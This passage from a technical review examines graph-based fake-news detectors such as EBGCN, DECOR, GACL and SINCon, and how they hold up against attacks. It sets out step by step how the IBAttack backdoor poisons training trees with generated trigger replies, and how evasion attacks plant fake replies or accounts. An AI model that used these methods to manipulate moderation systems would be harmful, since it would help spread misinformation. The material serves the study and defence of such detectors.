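The PHEME scores may also depend heavily on a few small events. BiGCN's accuracy is only 49.2%, but its weighted F1, the average of the class F1 scores weighted by class size, is 63.2. With PHEME's class sizes, no single set of predictions over all 2,402 rumours could produce such a large gap. An average over the nine events could, if some events consist mostly of one class. In the smaller sample of PHEME that Wu and Hooi used, the five largest events contained 96% of the posts. If Wei and colleagues gave every event equal weight, the four smallest could account for 44% of the final score while containing only a few percent of the rumours. A separate score for each event would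 show whether EBGCN led on most of them.

They also chose EBGCN's settings for PHEME using one of these events, the Charlie Hebdo attack. *All-in-one* used the same event to choose settings because the event's classes are balanced.

#### Early detection

In another test, Wei and colleagues gave the detectors only posts from before a deadline, or only a limited number of posts. EBGCN was again more accurate than BiGCN, which is evidence that edge inference can work on small trees. The test didn't measure how well EBGCN would resist early fake replies, because the small trees contained only posts already in the dataset.

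#### Relation types and the balance of the losses

Wei and colleagues tested one to five relation types. Two worked best on Twitter15, three on Twitter16 and four on PHEME. They suggest that relations between tweets became more complex as social media developed, but this does not fit the dates well. PHEME includes tweets about the Charlie Hebdo attack of January 2015, so it is not simply the newest of the three datasets.

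Wei and colleagues also varied γ to test whether the consistency loss helped. The best values were 0.4 on Twitter15 and 0.3 on the other two datasets, and accuracy was lowest at γ = 0. They write that γ = 0 removes the consistency training, and conclude that the training is effective. In their equation, however, γ multiplies the classification loss, so setting it to 0 would leave only the consistency loss. The model would then train without any labels and naturally do worst, so the result would not show whether consistency training helps.

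The text may be right and the equation wrong, with the two coefficients swapped. The settings in faknow fit this explanation better, because the default weight of its edge loss is 0.2, which is closer to the 0.3 or 0.4 that the text implies than to the 0.6 or 0.7 that the equation implies. If the text is right, the test does support consistency training on ordinary data. If the equation is right, the relevant comparison is with γ = 1, where only the classification loss remains.

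Even if the favourable explanation is right, the cause of the improvement remains unclear, because EBGCN differs from BiGCN in both its edge inference and its extra loss. The γ test covers only the loss. Testing edge inference requires a separate comparison with edge weights fixed at 1. Using one relation type is not enough, because EBGCN would still recalculate each weight.

#### One example of a weakened edge

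The only direct evidence about individual edges comes from one false rumour, which Wei and colleagues picked at random from PHEME. It has a source post and seven responses, three of them linked directly to the source. One of those three is irrelevant to the rumour, and EBGCN gave the edge between it and the source a lower weight, as in the worked example.

This example shows that the method can do what Wei and colleagues intended, but not how often it does. To measure this, they could have asked people to mark a few hundred replies as relevant or irrelevant and compared the answers with EBGCN's weights. The example also doesn't involve a manipulator. The irrelevant reply was easy to recognise because its text had little to do with the source, but a manipulator can choose text that seems relevant.

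### Do the gains reappear?

Other researchers have since used EBGCN as a baseline for their own detectors. In *Rumor Detection with Hierarchical Representation on Bipartite Adhoc Event Trees* (2023), Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran the published code for BiGCN and EBGCN and tuned each model on PHEME and RumorEval, a collection of 297 Twitter claims. Wei and several of the same co-authors retested both models on four two-class datasets in *A Unified Propagation Forest-based Framework for Fake News Detection* (2022).

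| Study | Dataset | BiGCN | EBGCN | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | PHEME, two classes | 85.9% | 86.5% | +0.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | RumorEval | 86.8% | 87.3% | +0.5 |
| Wei and colleagues (2022) | Twitter15, two classes | 94.2% | 94.9% | +0.7 |
| Wei and colleagues (2022) | Twitter16, two classes | 93.6% | 94.3% | +0.7 |
| Wei and colleagues (2022) | PolitiFact | 86.1% | 89.6% | +3.5 |
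| Wei and colleagues (2022) | GossipCop | 95.9% | 96.4% | +0.5 |

EBGCN scored higher in all six comparisons, but five of the differences are below one point. On RumorEval, half a point is one or two claims. The 3.5-point gain on PolitiFact is about three articles, because the test set was a quarter of 314 articles.

The 2022 comparison also included RumorGCN, a detector that handles several types of relation between posts. It was slightly more accurate than EBGCN on three of the four datasets, so modelling uncertain edges was not clearly better than RumorGCN's way of using multiple edge types.

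Neither of these studies repeats the test that produced the 20-point gain on PHEME. Zhang and colleagues separated rumours from non-rumours, while the original task was to decide whether a rumour was true, false or unverified. They also used five-fold cross-validation and do not mention keeping events apart, so the same event could appear in both the training and test data. Their much smaller gain therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the original result. The instructions in weilingwei96's *EBGCN*, the official code repository, list one script for preparing Twitter graphs and another for training, with no separate steps or settings for PHEME. Anyone checking the largest reported gain would have to work out part of the original setup themselves.

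## What happens when edge-reweighting and uncertainty-aware detectors are attacked

Wei and colleagues never tested EBGCN against a manipulator, but Jin and colleagues later tested their backdoor attack, IBAttack, on it. EBGCN gave the attacker's chosen label to more than 99% of manipulated trees. Because the attacker had altered EBGCN's training data, the result doesn't show how well a cleanly trained EBGCN would resist fake replies.

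### How IBAttack plants its trigger

Backdoor attacks on other kinds of graph often use a small cluster of linked nodes as the trigger. In a propagation tree, such a cluster would be easy to notice, and one of fixed size would not suit trees that range from a single post to thousands. IBAttack instead adds separate replies, each under a different existing post:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate detector on the original data.
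2. The attacker trains a small network, the generator, which takes the features of an existing post and produces the features of a fake reply to it.
3. The attacker picks 5% of the training trees outside the chosen class, adds fake replies equal to 10% of each tree's posts, and changes the trees' labels to the chosen one.
4. The platform trains its detector on this data. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds fake replies equal to 20% of the posts in a new tree.

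The generator learns from two losses. The attack loss is

log f(y) − log f(yₜ),

where f(y) is the surrogate's output for the tree's true label and f(yₜ) is its output for the attacker's chosen label. It falls as the surrogate moves towards the chosen label. The similarity loss makes each fake reply resemble the post it answers:

Σ max(0, T − cos(xᵤ, xᵥ)).

Here xᵤ and xᵥ are the feature vectors of the fake reply and the post above it, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. If the threshold T is 0.8, a reply with a similarity of 0.5 adds 0.3 to the loss, and a reply with a similarity of 0.8 or above adds nothing.

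IBAttack attaches the replies to posts that have many links or resemble the source post, but this choice made little difference. Against a plain GCN, the attack succeeded on 99% to 100% of trees with chosen positions and 95% to 99% with random ones. The replies' features mattered far more. When Jin and colleagues replaced the generated features with those of random posts from the same tree, success fell below 2%, probably because random posts have no common pattern for the detector to learn.

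A larger trigger at test time made the attack more successful, but a larger trigger in training made it less so. A detector that has learned to react to a small trigger may react more strongly to a larger one. Poisoning more of the training trees also made the attack more successful, with diminishing returns.

### EBGCN beside BiGCN

The table gives the results for the two detectors. The last column shows how much accuracy each lost on trees without the trigger, so a negative number means accuracy rose.

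| Dataset | Detector | Accuracy before poisoning | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | BiGCN | 81% | 100% | −1.2 |
| Twitter15 | EBGCN | 83% | 99.98% | 0.8 |
| Twitter16 | BiGCN | 86% | 100% | 0.8 |
| Twitter16 | EBGCN | 88% | 99.6% | 0.3 |
| PHEME, two classes | BiGCN | 83% | 99.3% | 0.1 |
| PHEME, two classes | EBGCN | 85% | 99.5% | 3.2 |

EBGCN was two points more accurate than BiGCN on clean data, but no harder to attack. Even its lead on clean data depends on the setup. When Xia and Jia ran both detectors, EBGCN trailed BiGCN on four of five datasets, by 3.2 points on Twitter15 and 6.5 on Weibo21, a newer Weibo collection. It was ahead only on Twitter16, by 0.1 points.

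EBGCN resisted the attack somewhat better when the attacker prepared the trigger on a different kind of detector. With GCN, GAT or GraphSAGE as the surrogate, the attack succeeded on 82% to 94% of Twitter16 trees against EBGCN, compared with about 96% against BiGCN. With GCN as the surrogate, the gap was about nine percentage points, or roughly 11 trees if the attacker targeted every eligible tree in the test set. On Twitter15 and PHEME, the attack succeeded against EBGCN at least 98.8% of the time.

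GAT, which also learns edge weights but has no consistency loss, was the most resistant detector. The attack succeeded against it on 68% of trees in Twitter16, 86% in Twitter15 and 99.5% in PHEME. Jin and colleagues suggest that GAT gives little weight to posts at the ends of branches, where IBAttack adds its replies. Learned edge weights may therefore offer some protection, but EBGCN's offered almost none in the same test.

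Jin and colleagues attribute their success against EBGCN to the similarity constraint, which they believe makes the fake edges look reliable. They did not test this by removing the constraint. The explanation also has a weakness, because the constraint uses cosine similarity while EBGCN uses distance. Suppose the feature vectors of a post and a fake reply have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If both vectors have length 1, the distance between them is √(1 + 1 − 1.6), or 0.63. If the reply's vector is five times as long, the similarity is the same but the distance is √(1 + 25 − 8), or 4.24. A reply can therefore satisfy the constraint and still be far from the post by EBGCN's measure.

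Mean pooling is a simpler explanation, and it also accounts for the attack's success against BiGCN, which doesn't reweight edges. After the attack, one sixth of the posts in the tree are fake, and they stay in the average whatever their edge weights.

### What a backdoor can show about evasion

In a backdoor attack, EBGCN learns its edge weights from the poisoned trees. If heavier edges to the trigger posts help it predict the attacker's false labels, training will make those edges heavier. The attack can therefore corrupt the part of EBGCN that should protect it. In an evasion attack, EBGCN learns its edge weights from clean data, so the attacker can only choose posts whose edges the trained model already weights heavily.

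The IBAttack result rules out the claim that EBGCN's design limits the influence of added replies however the model is trained. EBGCN may still learn to discount such replies when its training data are clean.

Testing the weaker claim would require adding the same trigger posts to test trees and having an EBGCN trained on clean data classify those trees. The posts might well fool it, because the generator learns to fool a surrogate that has never seen poisoned data. Jin and colleagues do not report this test, so it is unclear how much of their success rate comes from the backdoor and how much from the posts themselves.

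Fan and colleagues ran IBAttack as a comparison for their own evasion attack. It made the three UPFD detectors misclassify 84% to 92% of false PolitiFact items and 77% to 89% of false GossipCop items. If they trained those detectors on clean data, as they presumably did for the evasion attacks in the same comparison, the trigger posts can work without poisoning. They did not test EBGCN.

### The missing evasion test

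Wang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues also did not include EBGCN in their evasion tests. Zhang and colleagues reran HMIA-LLM only on BiGCN, GACL and GARD. In the abstract of the original HMIA-LLM paper, Luo and colleagues mention four target detectors without naming them, so EBGCN could be one of them.

The test would not be hard to run, because EBGCN's code is public and the model uses the same kind of propagation tree as BiGCN. Anyone who has already attacked BiGCN could give the altered trees to EBGCN and count the errors. EBGCN should find that test fairly easy to pass, since the attacker would have prepared the replies for a different detector. In a harder test, the attacker would choose replies using EBGCN's own gradients, including those that pass through its edge weights.

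### DECOR: correcting edges for popularity

The closest available evidence comes from DECOR, Wu and Hooi's detector for the news engagement graph. DECOR also learns new edge weights, but it uses popularity instead of text. Popular articles share many readers whether or not they are true, so a heavy edge between two obscure articles is more informative.

DECOR builds on the degree-corrected stochastic blockmodel, a statistical model of networks that separates a node's group from its overall number of links. In DECOR, an article's degree is the total weight of its edges. For each edge, a small neural network takes the edge's current weight and the degrees of the two articles, and estimates how much of the edge to keep. DECOR trains this neural network together with the detector, using the articles' labels.

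A simplified example shows how fake shares can get past this correction. Suppose a false article, the target, has an edge of weight 60 to another false article of degree 600, and an edge of weight 10 to a true article of degree 200. Dividing each weight by the neighbour's degree gives corrected weights of 60/600 = 0.10 and 10/200 = 0.05, so the false neighbour has two thirds of the total. (The target's own degree affects both edges equally, so it can be left out.)

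Now an attacker gets 20 accounts to share the target, each of which has shared the true article once. The weight of the edge to the true article rises to 30 and that article's degree to 220, which gives a corrected weight of 0.136. The false neighbour's share drops to 42%. Without the correction, its share would still be 60 out of 90, or 67%.

The correction made this attack easier because the true article was fairly obscure. If its degree had been 2,000, the false neighbour would have kept 87% of the corrected weight. An attacker who knew about the correction could therefore look for accounts that had shared little-known true articles. DECOR learns a more flexible rule than simple division, but its rule uses only the edge weight and the two degrees, not which accounts created the edge or when.

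Zhu and colleagues tested a version of DECOR that uses a GCN. The table gives its error rates before and after three attacks that each add the same number of accounts. The first chooses the accounts at random. The second, DICE, chooses at random from accounts that a surrogate model has labelled as the opposite type to the target. The third, GAFSI, uses gradients to choose the accounts.

| Items | No attack | Random accounts | Accounts of the opposite type | GAFSI |
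|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, false | 18% | 31% | 45% | 92% |
| PolitiFact, true | 10% | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| GossipCop, false | 7% | 6% | 9% | 78% |
| GossipCop, true | 4% | 13% | 15% | 24% |

GAFSI flipped DECOR's verdict on at least 90% of the false PolitiFact items that DECOR had classified correctly, and on at least 76% of those on GossipCop. Its surrogate models used propagation trees and the user–post graph rather than DECOR's graph of links between articles, but the shares it added changed those links as a side effect.

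DECOR held up much better on true items than a plain GCN on the user–post graph, where GAFSI raised the error rate to 95% on PolitiFact and 100% on GossipCop. On false GossipCop items, however, the plain GCN did better than DECOR, with an error rate of 57%. The two detectors use different graphs as well as different edge weights, so this comparison can't show whether DECOR's correction helps. That would require attacking the same GCN on the same graph of articles with the correction switched off, a test Zhu and colleagues do not report.

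### Successors that model uncertain structure

Wei and several co-authors followed EBGCN in 2022 with UPSR (uncertainty-aware propagation structure reconstruction). EBGCN can only adjust edges already in the tree, while UPSR also builds a second graph with links that the recorded tree may lack. It represents each post as a Gaussian distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers, and infers the links from the differences between these distributions.

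This could help when a platform has lost some replies, but it could also help a manipulator. A planted reply starts with one edge, but if its text resembles that of many genuine posts, UPSR might link it to those posts too and spread its content further.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation Structure-Semantic Transfer Learning for Robust Fake News Detection*, argue that detectors such as EBGCN and UPSR have a more basic problem. Misleading text leads to wrong edge weights, and wrong edges then spread misleading text. Their model, PSS-TL, tries to break this cycle by training two separate "teacher" networks:

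- The content teacher uses only the text of the article.
- The propagation teacher uses only the graph of articles with shared readers. It corrects the edges for popularity, much as DECOR does, and identifies each article by a number instead of its text.

A third network, the student, makes the final prediction. It combines the posts in each article's propagation tree and then passes the result between articles with shared readers. During training, one loss pulls the student's predictions towards the teachers' predictions. Another pulls the student's representation of each article towards the teachers' representations of the same article and away from those of other articles.

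On clean PolitiFact data, PSS-TL reached 93.2%, compared with 91.5% for UPSR, 89.9% for EBGCN and 84.6% for BiGCN. The test set has about 63 articles, so PSS-TL's lead over UPSR is about one article.

After training, text and structure are only partly separate. Fake replies can't change the article's text, but they change the propagation tree that the student uses, and fake shares change the links between articles. In Chen and colleagues' equations, the student uses the original links rather than the corrected ones, so the correction can help it only indirectly, through what it learned from the propagation teacher.

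### Random noise is not an attack

Chen and colleagues tested robustness by randomly hiding post features, the edges between posts, or both. PSS-TL was the most accurate detector at every noise level. Hiding edges did not always make the other detectors less accurate, and UPSR sometimes improved. This fits the earlier finding that randomly rewiring the edges barely affects accuracy on these datasets.

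On PolitiFact, EBGCN, UPSR and DECOR did worst when noise affected half of the features and half of the edges. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of noise make each other worse. A simpler possibility is that hiding both removes more information than hiding either one. They could have separated these explanations by comparing the combined effect with the sum of the two individual effects.

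None of these tests involved a manipulator. Random hiding removes information from the tree, whereas a fake reply adds false information. Suppose a false post has 20 replies, of which 12 express doubt (+1) and 8 endorse it (−1), and a detector labels the post false if the average is above zero. The average is 0.2. Hiding ten replies at random, by setting them to zero, lowers the average to 0.1 in expectation, so the label usually stays the same. Adding five fake endorsements to the original 20 replies lowers the average to −0.04, which flips the label.

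The DECOR results show the same gap in a real detector. On false GossipCop items, adding random accounts left the error rate almost unchanged, at 6%, while adding the same number of chosen accounts raised it to 78%. Testing only random additions would have made DECOR look robust on these items. PSS-TL's stability under random noise is useful evidence about incomplete data, but neither PSS-TL nor UPSR has a comparable result under a chosen attack.

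### Could uncertainty flag manipulated items?

A detector that gets manipulated items wrong could still be useful if it were unsure about them, because a platform could send uncertain items to human reviewers. Two kinds of GNN output an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. A *Bayesian* GNN treats its weights as uncertain. It classifies an item many times with slightly different weights, and disagreement between the answers indicates uncertainty. An *evidential* GNN estimates how much evidence there is for each label, and its uncertainty is high when the total is small.

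EBGCN's Bayesian component describes uncertainty about the edges, not the final label. It calculates each edge's variance from the distance between the two posts. In the earlier example, a genuine reply and a planted one were both at a distance of 1 from the source, so they would get the same variance, and a reviewer could not use it to decide which one to check.

An evidential detector could fail in a different way. With two labels, a common formula gives

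probability of "false" = (F + 1) / (F + R + 2)

and

uncertainty = 2 / (F + R + 2),

where F is the evidence that the item is false and R is the evidence that it is real. Suppose a false post starts with F = 8 and R = 2. The table compares what happens when three quarters of the evidence goes missing and when fake replies add 20 units to R.

| Situation | F | R | Probability of "false" | Uncertainty |
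|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 8 | 2 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Missing evidence | 2 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.44 |
| Fake replies | 8 | 22 | 28% | 0.06 |

Missing evidence rightly makes the detector less certain, but the fake replies make it both wrong and more certain if it treats them as ordinary evidence, as the attacker intends. A Bayesian GNN has a similar weakness if the fake replies look like posts from its training data, and GAFSI copies its replies from existing posts. A backdoor is even harder to flag by the detector's uncertainty, because the poisoned data train the detector to be confident whenever the trigger is present.

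HMIA-LLM stops adding replies as soon as the label flips, so it may leave many posts just past the threshold. A platform that reviewed every post with a probability between 40% and 60% could catch those. But the attacker could avoid review by adding more replies. If each fake reply adds one unit to R in the example, the seventh reply flips the label and the eleventh takes the post out of the review range. IBAttack's generator needs no such change, because its loss keeps falling as the true label's probability falls, even after the surrogate's prediction has changed.

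In the most relevant measurement, Wang and colleagues' attack on GAT succeeded nearly twice as often on false PolitiFact posts near the decision threshold as on other false PolitiFact posts. Uncertain predictions before an attack may therefore help a platform find posts that are easy to manipulate. To find posts that have already been manipulated, reviewers would need the predictions to remain uncertain after a successful attack, and this result doesn't show whether they do.

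Even a fairly good warning signal would produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 posts are manipulated, and the signal flags 60% of those and 5% of the rest, reviewers would receive 555 posts, only 60 (11%) of them manipulated. Checking the other 495 might still be worthwhile, since a detector is more likely to be wrong when its predictions are uncertain. But an attacker could also make harmless posts look uncertain to fill the review queue.

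A more promising signal might be disagreement between a detector that uses only the article's text and one that also uses replies and shares, because fake engagement can change only the second detector's prediction. PSS-TL already has both, in its content teacher and student, although Chen and colleagues do not use them this way. However, genuine replies also change predictions, especially when readers expose a convincing hoax. Reviewers could reduce their workload by checking only posts that the text-only detector labels false and the other labels true. That would catch attempts to make a false post look true, but would miss attempts to discredit a true one.

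## Training on altered trees: contrastive and adversarial methods

EBGCN learns only from trees as collected, but other methods alter the trees during training.

Suppose a detector gives a false post a 0.9 probability of being false, but only 0.4 once someone adds two fake replies. Ordinary training uses only the original tree, where the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. *Adversarial training* searches for alterations that raise the loss and trains on the altered copy with its correct label, which here adds a loss of −ln 0.4, or 0.92. Zeng and colleagues did this by retraining detectors on attacked user–post graph data. *Contrastive training* penalises the detector when the pooled vectors of a tree and its altered copy are far apart, and usually also when the vectors of different trees are close together.

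Contrastive training can work without labels, but a detector can also give two copies of a tree the same wrong label, so detectors are also trained with an ordinary classification loss. In both methods, the protection depends on how closely the alterations resemble those a manipulator makes.

### Simulated disguises

Yang and colleagues introduced an early version of adversarial training for rumour graphs in 2020. Their detector, CGAT, plays against a simulated attacker that changes the links between users, posts and comments:

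A′ = A + C ∘ S ∘ M.

A is the original table of links, with 1 for a link and 0 for none. The symbol ∘ multiplies tables entry by entry. C is +1 where a link could be added and −1 where one could be removed. M is 1 for changes that fit one of four disguises, such as a rumour spreader sharing normal posts, and 0 for all others. S sets the size of each change. If the attacker sets S to 0.3 for the link between a rumour and an opposing comment, its weight falls from 1 to 0.7.

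In each training step, the attacker adjusts S to raise the detector's loss on both the original and the altered graph, then the detector adjusts its weights to lower it. The attacker can change links between existing nodes but cannot add new comments, so CGAT never trains against the kind of attack that GAFSI and HMIA-LLM carry out.

| Version | Accuracy, Weibo | Accuracy, Twitter |
|---|---|---|
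| Text only | 88.2% | 85.4% |
| Text and original graph | 91.0% | 86.9% |
| Altered graph, any change allowed | 91.3% | 87.1% |
| Altered graph, only the four disguises (CGAT) | 94.0% | 89.2% |

These are all accuracies on clean data. Yang and colleagues did not test CGAT under attack, although they designed it to resist disguised rumours.

Even the gain on clean data may come from leaked test labels. M depends on which posts are rumours, because it lets a rumour gain links to honest users but lets a true post gain links only to rumour spreaders. Yang and colleagues write that they fix M in advance from the dataset, and do not mention leaving out the labels of the test posts. If M included those labels, the altered graph could have revealed some of them to the detector. This would also explain why almost all of the gain disappeared when they allowed any change to the graph.

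### One fake reply, and where it goes

Song, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested their detector under attack in *Adversary-Aware Rumor Detection*. They trained a text generator to write one fake reply per conversation and choose which post to answer. In their example, the predicted probability that the source post was a rumour ranged from 30% to 70% depending on where they attached the reply, so its position alone could decide the label.

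The training has three stages:

1. The generator learns to write realistic replies by predicting the next real reply in a conversation, while the detector learns to classify conversations.
2. The generator learns to make the detector give the wrong label. The detector stays fixed, and a second loss keeps the text close to human writing.
3. The detector trains on conversations that contain the generator's replies, with the correct labels. The generator stays fixed.

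The detector also has an "edge filter", which scores each edge's importance from the features of the two posts it joins. This makes the study the closest available test of learned edge weights against planted replies. However, the filter has no consistency loss, and it uses the two posts' full features, whereas EBGCN uses only the distance between them.

The table gives the accuracy under attack, with one fake reply per conversation.

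| Dataset | Neither defence | Edge filter only | Adversarial training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 62.2% | 71.1% | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| Twitter16 | 51.5% | 59.8% | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| PHEME | 74.6% | 74.9% | 78.5% | 82.5% |

Before the attack, the detectors without adversarial training scored between 84% and 93%. The edge filter recovered eight or nine points on the Twitter datasets and almost nothing on PHEME, while adversarial training recovered far more on all three. About three quarters of the items in both Twitter datasets are rumours, so always answering "rumour" would score about 75%, which makes the Twitter results without adversarial training worse than they look.

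One reply did this much damage in conversations that average between 18 and 28 posts. A likely reason is that the detector processes the whole conversation with a transformer, a network in which every word can affect the representation of every other. The planted text can therefore change the features of genuine posts before the edge filter has any effect.

The filter is also weak by design. According to the equation, it adds the importance score to the edge's existing weight of 1. If the score lies between 0 and 1, as it would with a sigmoid, the new weight lies between 1 and 2. The filter can then give a planted reply as little as half the weight of a trusted one, but it cannot remove the reply's influence, so a stronger filter might have done better.

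The results for adversarial training need caution too. Song and colleagues describe the attacker as having access to the detector's parameters, but they trained the generator only against the detector as it was before stage three. The 92.4% therefore measures how well the detector handles replies from a generator it has trained on, not replies from a new one that a manipulator could train.

The results on Twitter16 suggest that the detector may partly have learned to recognise the generator's replies. Without the edge filter, the adversarially trained detector scored 86.7% on attacked conversations but only 83.9% on clean ones. The fake replies may have revealed the correct label by arguing against it. In one published example, a reply says a rumour is "not a false alarm", and in another, a reply casts doubt on a true report. A detector that learned to treat such replies as evidence for the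 opposite label would do well on this test but badly against a different writer.

Training a generator is laborious because small changes to text are not possible in the way that small changes to numbers are. Ni, Li and Kao (2021), in *HAT4RD*, avoided the problem by adding noise directly to the vectors that represent words and posts. The noise is

r = εg / ‖g‖,

where g is the gradient of the loss and ε sets the size of the change. If g is (3, 4) and ε is 0.1, the noise is (0.06, 0.08), which moves the vector a distance of 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

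This training suits defending against a rumour spreader who rewords a post. In an example by Ni and colleagues, rewording a rumour about a shooting in Ottawa lowered an ordinary language model's confidence from 0.85 to 0.47. But a planted reply adds a whole new post rather than slightly changing existing ones. HAT4RD also processes posts as a sequence, without a reply tree.

### GACL: contrast with hard examples

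Sun, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Graph Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, combined contrastive and adversarial training in GACL. Its contrastive loss uses the labels to pull conversations of the same class together and push those of different classes apart. A separate module transforms features to produce conflicting examples, which GACL uses as especially difficult members of the "different" group. Sun and colleagues wanted the detector to cope with deliberately altered conversations, including those with added or deleted comments.

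GACL does well on clean data. Sun and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier detectors on three datasets. When Xia and Jia reran it, GACL beat BiGCN by about three points on Twitter15 and Twitter16 and by nearly five on Weibo.

GACL did not keep that lead under attack. Zhang and colleagues tested both detectors against HMIA-LLM, which adds up to 50 generated replies to each rumour. On Twitter, GACL was 14 to 31 points less accurate than BiGCN, depending on which of three surrogate detectors the attacker used. On Weibo, GACL was more accurate than BiGCN when the attacker used BiGCN as the surrogate, but less accurate with the other two.

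GACL was built to resist adversarial examples, but it was easier to fool than an older detector with no such training. One possible reason is that GACL's difficult examples come from transforming features, while the attack can add dozens of new posts, and training against one kind of change may not help against another.

### Choosing what to alter

Contrastive training teaches a detector to ignore whatever differs between two copies of a tree. This is useful when one copy lacks an advert for sunglasses, but if it lacks the only reply that links to a debunking, the detector learns to ignore the best evidence. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Semantic Evolvement Enhanced Graph Autoencoder* that contrastive rumour detectors depend on alterations that researchers find by trial and error, and that poor choices add noise and lower accuracy.

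Cui and Jia's detector, RAGCL, uses rules to avoid this. It drops posts, hides features and removes edges at random, with probabilities that depend on how central each post is. It never alters the source post, and it tends to keep deep replies and the posts around them.

Xia and Jia object that a post with few links can still be important, so their detector, RumorGuard, learns which posts to keep. It samples two copies of each tree from the posts with high importance scores and trains the detector to give them similar vectors. It also samples a copy from the low-scoring posts and pushes its vector away from the other two. RumorGuard was more accurate than RAGCL on all five datasets in their comparison, by 0.5 to 2.6 points. Xia and Jia call it robust, but they tested it only on clean data and in early detection, not under attack.

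### SINCon: evening out influence

SINCon, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, takes almost the opposite approach to RumorGuard. They argue that attackers succeed by targeting the few posts that most affect the prediction, so a detector should depend about equally on all posts. SINCon trains an existing detector, so it can be combined with BiGCN, GACL or Tao and colleagues' GARD.

The training proceeds as follows:

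1. SINCon scores each post's influence from numbers of links, √(dᵤdᵥ), as HMIA-LLM does when it places its replies. Here v can be a neighbour or the post itself.
2. It makes one copy of the tree with the top 10% of posts masked, which hides their information, and another with the bottom 10% masked.
3. The detector computes a pooled vector for the original and for each copy.
4. A contrastive loss pulls these three vectors together and pushes the original's vector away from those of other trees.

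In a tree of 20 posts where the source has 15 direct replies and one of these, A, has four replies of its own, the source has 15 links, A has five and every other post has one. The equation doesn't specify how to combine the values for different neighbours, but taking the largest gives 15 for the source, √75 (about 8.7) for A, √15 (about 3.9) for the other direct replies and √5 (about 2.2) for the replies to A. An average or a sum gives the same order. SINCon therefore masks the source and A in one copy, and two of the replies to A in the other.

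Cui and Jia try to protect these posts. Masking the source post can remove the claim, and the detector must then produce a similar vector from the replies alone. Training this way might make the detector less dependent on any one post, but it could also teach it to ignore the claim.

Let o be the vector of the original tree, t the vector with the top posts masked and b the vector with the bottom posts masked. SINCon measures the similarity of two vectors as

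S(x, y) = exp(cos(x, y) / τ),

where τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. The contrastive loss is

−log([S(t, b) + S(o, t) + S(o, b)] / N).

N adds up S(o, o) and the similarities between o and the three vectors of every other tree in the same training batch.

Suppose a batch has two trees, τ is 0.5, and every cosine between the two trees is 0.2. If the cosines among the three versions of the first tree are 0.8, the numerator is 3 × e^1.6 = 14.9, N is e² + 3 × e^0.4 = 11.9, and the loss is −0.23. If masking changes the vectors more and those cosines fall to 0.3, the numerator falls to 5.5 and the loss rises to 0.77. Minimising the loss therefore trains the detector so that its output changes little when posts are masked.

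Unlike GACL's, this loss ignores labels, so it pushes two rumours apart as strongly as it pushes a rumour and a true post apart. The labels enter through the rest of the objective:

L(original) + α₁[L(top masked) + L(bottom masked)] + α₂ × contrastive loss,

where L is the classification loss. Zhang and colleagues set α₁ to 0.00001 and α₂ to 0.01 on Twitter, and both to 0.0001 on Weibo.

### Results under attack

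The table shows the accuracy under attack without SINCon and with it. The attack changes only rumours.

| Surrogate | Target | Twitter | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN | BiGCN | 76.0% → 88.3% | 64.6% → 87.0% |
| BiGCN | GACL | 62.5% → 84.6% | 73.3% → 89.3% |
| BiGCN | GARD | 64.2% → 77.5% | 91.0% → 92.4% |
| GACL | BiGCN | 84.2% → 87.3% | 57.8% → 78.7% |
| GACL | GACL | 53.5% → 82.5% | 49.3% → 85.4% |
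| GACL | GARD | 66.0% → 83.3% | 90.2% → 91.7% |
| GARD | BiGCN | 77.9% → 83.3% | 56.5% → 79.7% |
| GARD | GACL | 56.7% → 85.0% | 50.0% → 78.0% |
| GARD | GARD | 68.5% → 77.1% | 71.9% → 82.3% |

Accuracy under attack rose in all 18 cases, by an average of 16.6 points. Accuracy on clean data fell by an average of 1.4 points and never by more than 2.7. This is the best published evidence that training on altered trees can protect a propagation-tree detector against added replies.

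The smallest gains may be noise. Without SINCon, a detector's clean accuracy should not depend on the attacker's surrogate, but GACL's clean accuracy on Twitter was 90.0%, 87.5% and 90.4% in the three sets of runs. Accuracy can therefore differ by nearly three points without any change in the defence. Most of the gains are much larger than this.

SINCon also leaves some detectors quite vulnerable. With GARD as both surrogate and target on Twitter, the protected detector scored 87.9% on clean data and 77.1% under attack. The attack changes only rumours, which make up half of the data, so the share of rumours the detector caught fell by about 22 points. For BiGCN in the same setting, the estimated fall was only about four points.

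Zhang and colleagues do not state whether the surrogate was also trained with SINCon, so it is unclear how strongly the attack tested the defence. The attack stops adding replies when the surrogate's label flips. With an unprotected surrogate, it could stop before adding enough replies to fool a protected target.

Because the attack leaves true posts alone, a detector could also score well by treating any sign of planted replies as evidence of a rumour. A manipulator could then get a true post flagged as a rumour by adding such replies to it. The small loss of accuracy on clean data doesn't rule out this shortcut, since clean trees contain no planted replies. Luo and colleagues found that HMIA-LLM could also make detectors misclassify true posts, so it would be easy to extend the experiment to attacks on true posts.

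### Where the gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of SINCon with BiGCN as both surrogate and target:

| Version | Twitter, clean | Twitter, attacked | Weibo, clean | Weibo, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.8% | 76.0% | 91.4% | 64.6% |
| Masked trees, no contrastive loss | 89.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 75.0% |
| Contrastive loss, nothing masked | 87.5% | 87.3% | 91.4% | 76.0% |
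| Random posts masked | 82.0% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 80.2% |
| Full SINCon | 90.2% | 88.3% | 90.9% | 87.0% |

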